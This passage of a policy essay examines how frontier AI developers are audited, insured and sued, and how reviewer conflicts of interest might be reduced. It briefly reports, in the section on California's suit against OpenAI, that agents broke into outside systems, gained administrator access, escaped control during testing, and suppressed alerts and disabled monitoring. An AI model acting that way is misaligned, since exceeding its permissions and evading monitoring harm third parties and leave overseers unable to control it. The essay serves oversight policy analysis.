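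The Business Software Alliance (2025), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and the accounting firm EY, objected that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules for auditors' professional conduct and enough resources. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told state senators that a bill to register third-party AI auditors was premature and that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal's *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025).

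The groups had a good point about the register. AB 1405 required auditors to follow generally accepted best practices when hardly any existed. A firm with no useful skills could have written down a procedure, paid the fee and advertised itself as registered with the state. Bauer-Kahan accepted an amendment requiring auditors to document their claims about how well their methods worked, but somebody would still have had to judge the documents. Even experienced evaluators struggle without standards, as METR's widely differing time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol showed.

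Instead of audits, the alliance wanted companies to run risk management programmes and write impact assessments, which describe how a system might harm people and what the company will do about it. These are useful, but the company does them itself, so the conflict of interest remains. They also need standards, and if nobody knows how to audit a frontier model, its developer can't be sure how to assess it either.

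Waiting for standards may take a very long time, because people rarely write them before they are needed. American insurers began inspecting steam boilers in 1866, but engineers did not agree on a national boiler code until 1914. The alliance's letter notes that international bodies create standards "as needs arise", and a law requiring audits would create a need. A 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, found that audits and technical standards were developing at the same time, a finding quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The report also recommended that auditors disclose their methods so that others could check their work, especially where there were no agreed standards to follow.

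California's experience suggests that reasonable objections can together put off audits indefinitely. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office later announced a plan to pair Bauer-Kahan's register with a state commission that would write safety standards. The Chamber opposed the commission too, and the legislature dropped it.

MINT Research reports that Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits from 1 January 2028. That gives auditors about 18 months to prepare. Compliance is also easier to audit, because checking whether a company kept its promises doesn't require an agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. The argument for delaying audits is stronger for adequacy assessments, which depend more on such measures.

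### False assurance

Keller Scholl, an independent policy analyst, argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that even with agreed standards, licensed verifiers will do the least that government requires and then compete on speed and price. A more thorough verifier would take longer, charge more and lose clients, much as a credit rating agency could lose business before 2008 by refusing to give risky mortgage securities top ratings.

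In some markets, customers counter lax checking. Someone buying a building, for example, wants strict fire safety. Scholl suspects that some AI customers would prefer a lightly checked developer, because they would take light checking as a sign that it had focused on features.

Officials could assign verifiers at random to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. Scholl replies that this would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive verifiers to invent better tests. Rewarding verifiers for finding real faults would restore some of that competition, but officials would need expertise to do it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, argues in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that a government able to police a market of verifiers properly would have much less need to hire them.

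Neither argument shows that a weak audit is worse than none. A clean report does harm only if people relax more than it justifies. Suppose a weak review lowers the estimated chance of a serious fault from 10% to 9.4%, as in the earlier example where each step succeeds half the time. If people then rely on the model 7% more, they will be slightly worse off than with no audit. A government licence probably increases reliance by much more than 7%.

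The danger is greater when a law builds in the extra trust, as an early version of California's SB 813 did by shielding certified developers from liability. Weil points out that such a shield rewards only the steps needed for certification, whereas liability rewards any precaution worth its cost.

Scholl does not propose a replacement for audits. Weil would keep private inspection but have insurers do it.

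### Making insurers the inspectors

Weil's scheme would work like this:

1. A law requires frontier developers to carry liability insurance and sets the minimum amount.
2. Before selling a policy, an insurer examines how much computing power a developer uses, how its models perform in evaluations and how widely it deploys them. The insurer can hire its own specialists or pay an outside evaluator.
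3. The insurer sets a premium that covers the losses it expects. It charges more when it can't tell how large the risk is, so a developer can save money by being easier to inspect.
4. The policy covers all the developer's operations for a year. The insurer can insist on repairs, and it reconsiders the price if the developer starts a new frontier training run or releases a model's weights, which lets anyone run it.
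5. If the developer causes harm for which it is liable, the insurer pays the victims up to the policy's limit.

An auditor earns the same fee whether its opinion is right or wrong, at least until an error is discovered, and the FRONTIER Act would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits. An insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own money. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion in insured damage. The insurer would expect to pay $20 million a year. If a $5 million improvement in containment halved the chance, the insurer would save $10 million. It could offer the developer a $7 million premium cut for making the improvement, which would leave both better off.

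Requiring insurance also extends the reach of liability. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of damages above that level doesn't deter it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". It has little reason to insure against losses it would never pay, which is why Weil wants to make insurance compulsory.

Weil argues, optimistically, that government could run this system without understanding AI, because officials would only set the amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent. But to tell whether an insurer has enough capital, officials must know roughly how much it might have to pay, and nobody knows that for frontier AI. Their job would still be easier than judging the safety of each model.

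### Do insurers make their clients safer?

Insurance can also make people careless, because somebody else will pay for the damage. Economists call this moral hazard, and Weil's plan depends on insurers reducing risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurers often reduce the risks they cover. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can require it, lower its premiums and take customers from its rivals. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, they describe pollution insurers that send engineers to examine landfills and car insurers that fund an institute to crash-test new models. They also note that an insurer loses profit if it sets inaccurate premiums, whereas a government agency doesn't bear the cost of its mistakes.

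Critics of audits draw some of their best evidence from underground fuel tanks. By the mid-1990s, the state funds that paid to clean up leaks in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund, while Michigan closed its own and left tank owners to buy private insurance, according to the Cato Institute. Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace tanks that were likely to leak. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) estimated that Michigan's switch cut leaks by more than 20%, or more than 3,000 over eight years.

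Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, answered in 2022 that insurers mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates. The Michigan result fits their argument. It compared private insurance with a public fund that gave owners little reward for care, so it shows that well-priced insurance works better than badly priced insurance, not that insured owners were more careful than owners who had to pay for their own leaks. But many small owners could not have paid for theirs. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, point out that small firms can escape fines by declaring bankruptcy, which makes insurance more useful.

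Abraham and Schwarcz also collected cases in which insurers underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged clients to tick boxes and hide information (Trout, 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Cyber insurance, probably the closest precedent for AI, has had similar problems. Cyber insurers still rely on long questionnaires, partly because clients dislike anything more intrusive and might go to a competitor (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). Questionnaires often miss how a company has set up its defences, so insurers base most premiums on a client's revenue or industry, and a company that improves its security may save nothing.

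The insurers also failed to foresee a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020, and then doubled or tripled many clients' premiums. After an attack, the lawyers an insurer supplies sometimes prefer to keep no record of which safeguards were in place, in case it comes out in court. Insurers thus show the same reviewer deference and checklist compliance as auditors.

An insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful of clients, each paying very large premiums, so it could afford to examine them more closely than cyber insurers examine theirs. But it would also be reluctant to lose any of them. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, therefore wants to avoid competition between insurers. Trout proposes a narrow requirement to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its clients. Each developer would help pay for the others' accidents,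 so it would have a reason to want strict inspections. But the mutual's inspectors would still work for the companies they inspected, and those companies might all prefer lenient inspections if the public would bear the worst losses anyway.

Insurers would also need outside evaluators. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* calls missing information the most basic problem, because insurers can't see which models a client runs or whether its claimed safeguards exist. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that independent verification would make frontier AI insurable. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage* proposes an independent body between insurer and client, like a credit rating agency. That comparison is discouraging, because the companies being rated usually pay the agencies. Weil's plan is better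 because the insurer, rather than the developer, could hire the evaluator. But the evaluator would still need access, and a developer may be slow to hand over evidence that could raise its premium or help someone sue it.

### Catastrophes and the nuclear precedent

Insurers can price car crashes because crashes are frequent, fairly small and mostly unrelated. AI losses may be none of these, since many companies rely on the same few models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are unrelated, an insurer covering all the companies expects to pay about $100 million a year and will very rarely pay more than $200 million. If the companies all use one model and a single flaw would hit them together, the average is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. It then needs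 about 50 times as much capital, and it might take a century to learn whether the 1% was right.

Policy limits also keep the largest losses out of the premium. If a developer has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected loss to society is $1 billion a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion expects to lose only $1 million. A developer that eliminated the danger would save about $1 million a year on its premium, a thousandth of the expected loss it prevented.

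Weil accepts this, and would keep public oversight for extreme risks and make insurers liable for false risk assessments. Weil also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring, make extreme ones less likely. That is plausible for agents that break out of a test environment, but less so for a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, because there may be no smaller accidents for an insurer to learn from.

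Nuclear power is the usual precedent for insuring such a risk. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a US nuclear plant now carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of every large reactor in the country must contribute up to a fixed sum, which brings the total to about $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide how to compensate the remaining victims. This cap made American plants insurable by excluding the full cost of the worst accidents from the price of insurance. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident, including work on the ruined plant, at well over $100 billion.

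Insurers inspect nuclear plants. In an essay on AI liability, Reddy describes how the insurers' engineers built their own risk models and sent safety recommendations to operators. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also stations inspectors at every plant, so the nuclear industry is not evidence that insurance can replace public inspection.

Weil suggests that AI developers could share the cost of a catastrophe as reactor owners do. A similar proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) is meant to give each company a reason to monitor its rivals. The cost would be spread less widely than in nuclear power, which has more than 90 reactors to share it. If six developers each owed up to $10 billion, they would raise at most $60 billion, far less than the $16 trillion that COVID-19 cost the United States, according to an estimate Weil cites.

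AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster happens. This guarantees that the money exists, but an independent reviewer would still have to decide whether an event met the definition, and investors would want evaluations before buying the bonds.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A lawsuit doesn't require anyone to estimate the cost of a catastrophe in advance. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by making misleading statements about safety and letting agents enter other organisations'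 systems without permission. It also alleges that unsafe testing made OpenAI a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a community or a considerable number of people.

Besides its claims about Hugging Face, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, and that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI itself told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of those incidents were attacks on other companies.

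Bonta says the break-in was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The suit also accuses the company of ignoring or missing earlier signs that agents had escaped, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, a fact that helps the state. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

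A trial could answer questions that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded, including whether the company's safeguards had worked. California can demand internal messages and question executives under oath about what they knew and why they carried on. OpenAI's lawyers can cross-examine the state's experts, which is a harsher test than most audit reports face. A judge could then decide whether OpenAI's promises were deceptive and order changes that an auditor could only recommend. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants the court to make OpenAI adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments.

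Most civil suits settle, often without an admission, and judges can seal evidence that contains trade secrets. Litigation is also slow. Californian local governments brought a public nuisance case against lead paint manufacturers in 2000, and it ended with a $305 million settlement in 2019. The trial court found that the companies had promoted the paint for homes while knowing that it was harmful, but a similar delay in AI would span many generations of models.

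The fines could be trivial or very large. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, caps penalties at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people, as Schwarcz and Wolff note. Under the older law that Bonta is using, the state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. But California courts have sometimes counted each misleading communication as a violation, which is how Johnson & Johnson came to owe $302 million over its pelvic mesh implants.

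Weil's bolder proposal is to award punitive damages for near misses, large enough to reflect the catastrophe that a company's conduct might have caused. A court would then have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and would face the same uncertainty as an insurer.

Lawsuits may also discourage openness. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. It also cites OpenAI's research on why more capable models are harder to supervise. A company that expects its publications to appear in a complaint may publish less and hesitate to invite outside investigators. Bonta argues that OpenAI has not been open enough, and his office says the company has left detailed questions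 unanswered. California could reduce the problem by asking for lower penalties when a company discloses an incident promptly.

The state will need outside experts to read the agents' logs and explain them to a judge, and many people with the right experience rely on AI companies for access. If California wins, someone will also have to check that OpenAI has built what the court ordered, and courts sometimes appoint a monitor for this. The monitor would do much the same work as an auditor but would answer to the judge, and OpenAI could not end the arrangement by declining to renew a contract.

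## Whether a reviewer can report against the company that pays or admits it

Most reviewers of AI companies are in a weaker position than a court-appointed monitor. The company usually chooses them, may pay them, and nearly always decides whether they can come back. Reviewers defer to the company because they depend on it in these ways. California and Illinois passed laws in 2026 on auditors' conflicts of interest, but both states still let a company choose and pay its own auditor.

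### How dependence changes a reviewer's judgement

Accountants have long faced this problem. US law requires every publicly traded company to hire and pay an outside auditor. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, explain why these auditors so often sided with their clients. A company could replace an auditor who criticised it, and research had found that companies were more likely to switch after a critical report. Auditors often took jobs with their clients. Accounting firms also sold consulting to the companies they audited, and by 1999 non-audit work brought in 66% of the major firms' revenue and 70% of their profits.

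When a big firm loses a client, the people who work on the account can have more to lose than the firm does. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron, collected about $52 million from it in 2000, well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but the partner who ran the account had far more at stake. The same may be true at Accenture. Losing Anthropic's fees would barely affect the firm, but the people it sends there might lose the most interesting work of their careers.

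Probably few of these auditors decided to lie. Moore and colleagues argue that unconscious bias is much more common than corruption, because people examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence without noticing. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this experimentally in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) and found that affiliation with an interested party easily swayed participants' judgements, even when they had a clear incentive to be objective. Participants' private judgements matched their public statements, which suggests that they believed what they said.

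An evaluator's sincere assurance that it was impartial is weak evidence. METR's researchers were unusually candid in admitting that concern about future invitations had affected some of their judgement calls at OpenAI, but even they could report only the influence they had noticed.

Bias can also build up over several years. Moore and colleagues imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass in the first year. In the second year, the auditor overlooks something slightly worse to avoid admitting the first mistake. By the third year, the auditor is approving a clear violation, and by the fourth, helping the client hide it. The same could happen to someone evaluating AI models. An evaluator who accepts a weak argument that one model is safe will find it awkward to reject the same argument for the next model, which may be far more capable.

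People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. This matters for AI reviews because a review of a company's risk report starts from the company's own conclusion. As an easy precaution, reviewers could write down their own estimate of the risk before they read the company's.

Working closely with people creates loyalty even when no money changes hands. Several studies that Moore and colleagues cite found that audits got worse the longer the auditor had worked with the client. Embedded evaluators will share offices and lunches with the people whose work they judge, so they may find it harder to write about problems, even though they will hear about more of them than a visitor would.

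### What evaluators say about the pressure

In October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, CalMatters reported. METR takes no fees from these companies, so the pressure on it comes mostly from wanting to be invited back. State legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who has heard similar accounts from evaluators, asked what they avoid saying in order to keep their access and contracts, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

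Both accounts are testimony, and neither establishes how often evaluators have dropped a finding or how serious the dropped findings were. Bauer-Kahan's is second-hand and supports a law she wrote. Saurous's is more persuasive, because an evaluator has little to gain from suggesting that its own reports may be too gentle. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's arguments and unflattering facts about OpenAI, so the pressure clearly doesn't silence it altogether.

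Researchers could measure some of the effect by comparing the private reports that evaluators give to companies with the versions they publish. They could also ask two evaluators to assess the same model, one who hopes to be invited back and one who does not. The companies would have to agree to either study.

### When a soft report pays

The numbers in this example are invented. An evaluator has found a serious fault and must choose between a frank report and a soft one. A frank report may lose it the client. A soft report costs it something only if somebody finds out. If the evaluator considers nothing but money, softness pays when:

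(chance of losing the client) × (years of future fees) × (annual fee) > (chance of exposure) × (penalty)

Suppose a reviewer who writes a frank report has a 50% chance of losing a client that would otherwise pay $2 million a year for five more years. The expected loss is 0.5 × 5 × $2 million, or $5 million. If a soft report has a 5% chance of being exposed and the penalty is $20 million, its expected cost is 0.05 × $20 million, or $1 million. On these assumptions, the reviewer expects to lose $4 million less by writing the soft report.

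Each of the usual remedies changes a different term:

| Remedy | Term it changes | Expected loss from a frank report | Expected cost of a soft report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $5 million | $1 million |
| Officials assign the reviewer, whatever it reports | Chance of losing the client falls from 50% to 0 | $0 | $1 million |
| The reviewer must leave after one more year | Years of future fees fall from 5 to 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
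| A second reviewer exposes one soft report in five | Chance of exposure rises from 5% to 20% | $5 million | $4 million |
| The penalty is five times larger | Penalty rises from $20 million to $100 million | $5 million | $5 million |

Assigning reviewers to companies is the only change that would, by itself, make a frank report the better choice for the reviewer. Requiring reviewers to leave after a year would also work if combined with second reviews, favoring the frank report by $4 million to $1 million. Larger penalties would have limited effect, even if they look easy to legislate, because a small evaluator that owed $100 million would go bankrupt and the FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits anyway.

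The table leaves out pooled funding because it helps only if someone other than the company also chooses the reviewer. If the company still chooses, the evaluator stands to lose the same $2 million a year whether the money comes from the company or from a fund.

The formula applies to unpaid evaluators too. METR would lose no fees if OpenAI stopped inviting it, but it would lose access to models and records that it can't get anywhere else. If it valued a year of that access as highly as $2 million in fees, it would face the same temptation.

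Many evaluators would write the frank report regardless, because they care about the danger or about their reputation for honesty. The formula's more serious limitation is that it describes only a deliberate choice to soften a report. A penalty deters people who know they are softening a report, but has much less effect on those who sincerely believe the fault was minor. Removing the evaluator's stake in the answer should help in both cases, which is a reason to prefer assigning evaluators over fining them.

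### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best test of these remedies comes from pollution control. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. The High Court there had required highly polluting plants to commission yearly audits since 1996. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure the plant's emissions.

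The scheme already had several of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. None of these safeguards worked well. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (some $480) for an audit, less than a proper set of measurements would usually have cost, and some auditors were evidently inventing their readings.

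The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half at random for a new system, which worked like this:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The money came from funds raised for the study, so the plants paid nothing.
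3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew this might happen but not where.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

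Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants under the old system without warning the auditors. Those auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a harmful air pollutant. The back-checks found 59% of readings over the limit. Across all the pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Even if better auditors joined the new system, that can't fully explain the improvement, because some firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one. Some false reporting continued. For suspended particles, 39% of auditors' readings under the new system fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

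Plants in the new system also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary). Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from an honest report. Honest audits might have changed little without enforcement. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten.

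#### Why the parts are hard to separate

Every plant in the new system got random assignment, higher pay and back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that paying for accuracy improved reporting further in the second year, but that evidence did not come from random variation between plants.

They also give reasons to think the parts depended on one another. An auditor with a reputation for leniency would still have attracted clients if back-checks had been the only change. Assignment alone would have failed if the fee had not covered the cost of taking samples. With higher pay but no back-checks, a plant could still have offered the auditor something extra for a good report.

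Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015. An AI law that borrowed only random assignment would be relying on an experiment that did not test that measure on its own.

#### Why AI would be harder

An engineering college can check a chimney reading by repeating it ten days later with the same kind of instrument, but AI evaluators have no such instrument. METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on how it counted cheating, so a different answer from a second evaluator would not have shown that the first was biased. Paying reviewers for accuracy has the same weakness, because the payer has to know the right answer first.

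Some parts of an AI review are easier to repeat than others. A second team can rerun a test with the same settings, check whether the agents' logs support a claim, or try an attack that the first team reported as blocked. Officials could also plant faults in a test system and pay evaluators for finding them. These checks would be better at catching lazy or fabricated work than at catching a lenient judgement about whether a safeguard is adequate.

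Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms for hundreds of plants, so a rejected auditor could find other work and an assigned one might never see the same plant again. In AI, perhaps only a handful of organisations could assess a handful of developers well, so the same reviewers and developers would soon meet again.

AI evaluation also has less outright fraud to eliminate, because METR and Apollo Research are not selling cheap certificates without doing the tests. The Gujarat result is good evidence that changing who hires and pays reviewers can change what they report, but it is poor evidence of how large the change would be in AI.

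### What happened in credit rating

Credit rating agencies originally sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging borrowers instead in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. In a 2012 paper, Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Few studies isolate the effect of payment as clearly, although the paper covers only two agencies and one change in who paid.

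Later research found similar results. In work that Duflo and colleagues cite, Strobl and Xia compared a rating agency that borrowers paid with one that investors paid. The gap between their ratings was wider for companies that probably had more business to offer the first agency. Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, so an agency can publish a less accurate rating than its own staff could provide. The size of the disagreement between the two teams predicted later downgrades.

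Moody's, which issuers pay to rate their securities, gave thousands of mortgage securities its top rating in 2006, and 83% of them were later downgraded, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. Payment doesn't fully explain the bad ratings. The rating agencies' models also underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, and an agency paid by investors could have made the same mistake. AI evaluators have both problems, because the science of evaluation is immature and their clients want favorable findings.

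### Enron and the inspection of auditors

Enron's accounts overstated its profits by $650 million before the company collapsed in 2001. Andersen had approved those accounts while also working as Enron's consultant. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed limits on such consulting in 2000, Enron's chairman sent it a letter defending the arrangement. According to Moore and colleagues, Andersen's lead partner on the Enron account had written the letter.

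The accounting firms lobbied hard against the proposal, and 46 members of Congress contacted the SEC to question it. The SEC settled for requiring companies to disclose how much they paid their auditors for other work. This informed investors of the conflict of interest but didn't remove it. Disclosure may even backfire, because some advisers feel freer to give biased advice once they have warned the recipient.

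Andersen also had an internal group to hold its auditors to professional standards, but senior people at the firm overruled it on Enron. In 2002 prosecutors charged Andersen over the destruction of Enron documents, and its business collapsed within months. The risk of a penalty this large had not made Andersen careful enough. That risk was remote and uncertain, while Enron paid its fees every year.

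Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, so the board is a test of whether inspection can help while that conflict of interest remains.

Outside inspection seems to make auditors more willing to report against the companies that pay them. Some governments, including China's, refused for years to let the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, inspect auditors on their territory. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors that the board could inspect with auditors that it couldn't. The auditors open to inspection warned more often that a client might fail, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also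 manipulated reported earnings less. The two groups had not differed in these ways before inspections began.

But inspection has not made audits reliably good. In 2023 the board found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it examined. The board picks riskier audits to examine, so the rate across all audits is probably lower.

The prospect of jobs at audit firms has also been a problem for the board. From 2015, KPMG hired several of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect. In 2019 the firm paid $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating in its training exams. Surprise checks on AI verifiers would be just as easy to spoil, since only a few people would know the schedule and most of them would be attractive recruits.

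### Who chooses and pays under the new laws

The four main American texts on AI auditors all forbid or discourage some conflicts of interest. None takes the choice of reviewer away from the company:

| | SB 813 (California) | AB 1405 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) | FRONTIER Act (federal bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The company, if it wants one | The company | The company | The company, from licensed bodies for adequacy assessments |
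| Can the company pay? | Yes, at market rates | Yes, a reasonable amount | Yes | Yes for compliance audits; not stated for adequacy assessments |
| Can pay depend on the result? | No | No specific rule | No | No for compliance audits; left to regulations for adequacy assessments |
| Can the reviewer take a job with the company? | No specific rule | Not during the audit | No specific rule | Left to regulations |
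| Does government routinely get the full report? | No | No | No | Yes for adequacy assessments |

The ban on results-based pay is sensible but narrow. It stops a company from offering a bonus for a clean report. The company can still pay the agreed fee for a critical report and hire a different reviewer the next year, which is the danger in the earlier example.

#### California

SB 813, as reproduced by GovBuddy, would require state officials to consider whether a would-be verifier can keep its financial relationships from affecting its judgement. A verifier would also have to report each year on changes in its funding that bear on its independence. The bill would let officials either set strict rules or accept a well-written conflict-of-interest policy.

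CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the final text of Bauer-Kahan's law on AI auditors, which Newsom signed in September. The law covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it probably doesn't cover evaluations of what a model can do. From January 2029, anyone selling a covered audit must be registered, although Newsom has ordered officials to move faster.

Registered auditors may not review their own work or accept a client if a financial or business relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An ordinary fee does not count as such a relationship. A person can't take part in an audit if they had a significant role in its subject while working for the company during the previous 12 months.

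The enacted law's rule on future jobs is much weaker than the one-year wait in the draft that the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 1405 (AI auditors)* reproduces. It bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so they can apply as soon as their part ends.

Licensed accountants can instead follow their profession's conflict rules, which are detailed and in some respects stricter, but Andersen's accountants also had professional rules.

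AB 1405's most useful clause may be the one that forbids an auditor to stop its employees from reporting violations to the state or to punish them for doing so. A junior analyst who watched a manager delete a finding could tell the attorney general. This makes exposure more likely at almost no cost, and it might have helped the people at Andersen whose objections had no effect.

#### Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits and forbids the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. The auditor must also list its staff's conflicts of interest in the report.

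A "financial interest" is clearest when one party owns shares in the other. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic is a harder case. If Anthropic chose Accenture for its Illinois audit, a court might have to decide whether a shared sales effort counts as a financial interest. California's wording would handle this better because it covers business relationships generally.

In Illinois, an auditor who is lenient with a client seems unlikely to be caught. The company gives the state a redacted copy of the audit report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. Officials may struggle to recognize a lenient audit if they can't read the evidence behind it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes penalties for developers of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.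 Because these penalties apply to developers, a lenient auditor would mostly be risking its reputation.

#### The federal bill

The FRONTIER Act applies the same clauses on financial interests and results-based pay to its yearly compliance audits. It leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to the new Under Secretary for AI Security. The version published by the U.S. House of Representatives requires those rules to cover verifiers' funding sources, revenue and staff.

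To get a licence, a verifier must show its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", which is hard to reconcile with having only AI companies as clients. The Under Secretary might read this strictly and reject a firm that earned most of its income from two developers, or read it loosely and accept any firm that owned no shares in them. It is also unclear whether METR's free computing credits would count against it.

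The bill would open reviews to more scrutiny than the state laws do, because officials would see the full report, could ask for the supporting material and could have the findings checked. This resembles the American system for inspecting financial auditors, which has improved audits without changing who pays for them.

### Remedies in a small field

#### Assigning reviewers

Having officials assign reviewers, as California's expert panel suggested, addresses the problem most directly. With six developers and four qualified verifiers, a random draw each year would send a verifier back to the same developer about one year in four. The verifier would know that it would review the developer again, but its report would not affect when.

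With such a short list, officials can exclude few verifiers for conflicts of interest. If one verifier had recently hired the developer's staff and another sold it consulting, only two would be left to choose from. Officials might also assign a cybersecurity specialist to a company whose main problem was biology. They could reduce this risk by drawing a lead reviewer at random and letting it bring in specialists.

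When the government assigns verifiers to companies, it becomes their real client. Officials might give very little work to a verifier that embarrassed a company with friends in the White House. A public random draw would be harder to abuse than letting an official choose, so the draw matters nearly as much as taking the choice away from companies.

#### Pooling the money

Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a common pool, Jefferson Public Radio reported. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. A voluntary pool would be fragile because its largest contributors could threaten to leave if an evaluator became too critical.

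A compulsory levy would be safer. Publicly traded American companies already pay one to fund the board that inspects their auditors. Levi and colleagues explain that Illinois will charge large AI developers fees to cover the cost of administering its new law, and legislators could extend those fees to cover audits. The sums would be trivial for companies that spend billions on AI. The levy should also fund computing power, so that investigators don't need credits from the company they are investigating.

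Pooling also makes an evaluator completely dependent on a single funder, whereas an evaluator with six clients can survive losing one. The pool's managers should therefore award grants for several years at a time and publish their reasons for ending a grant.

#### Rotation

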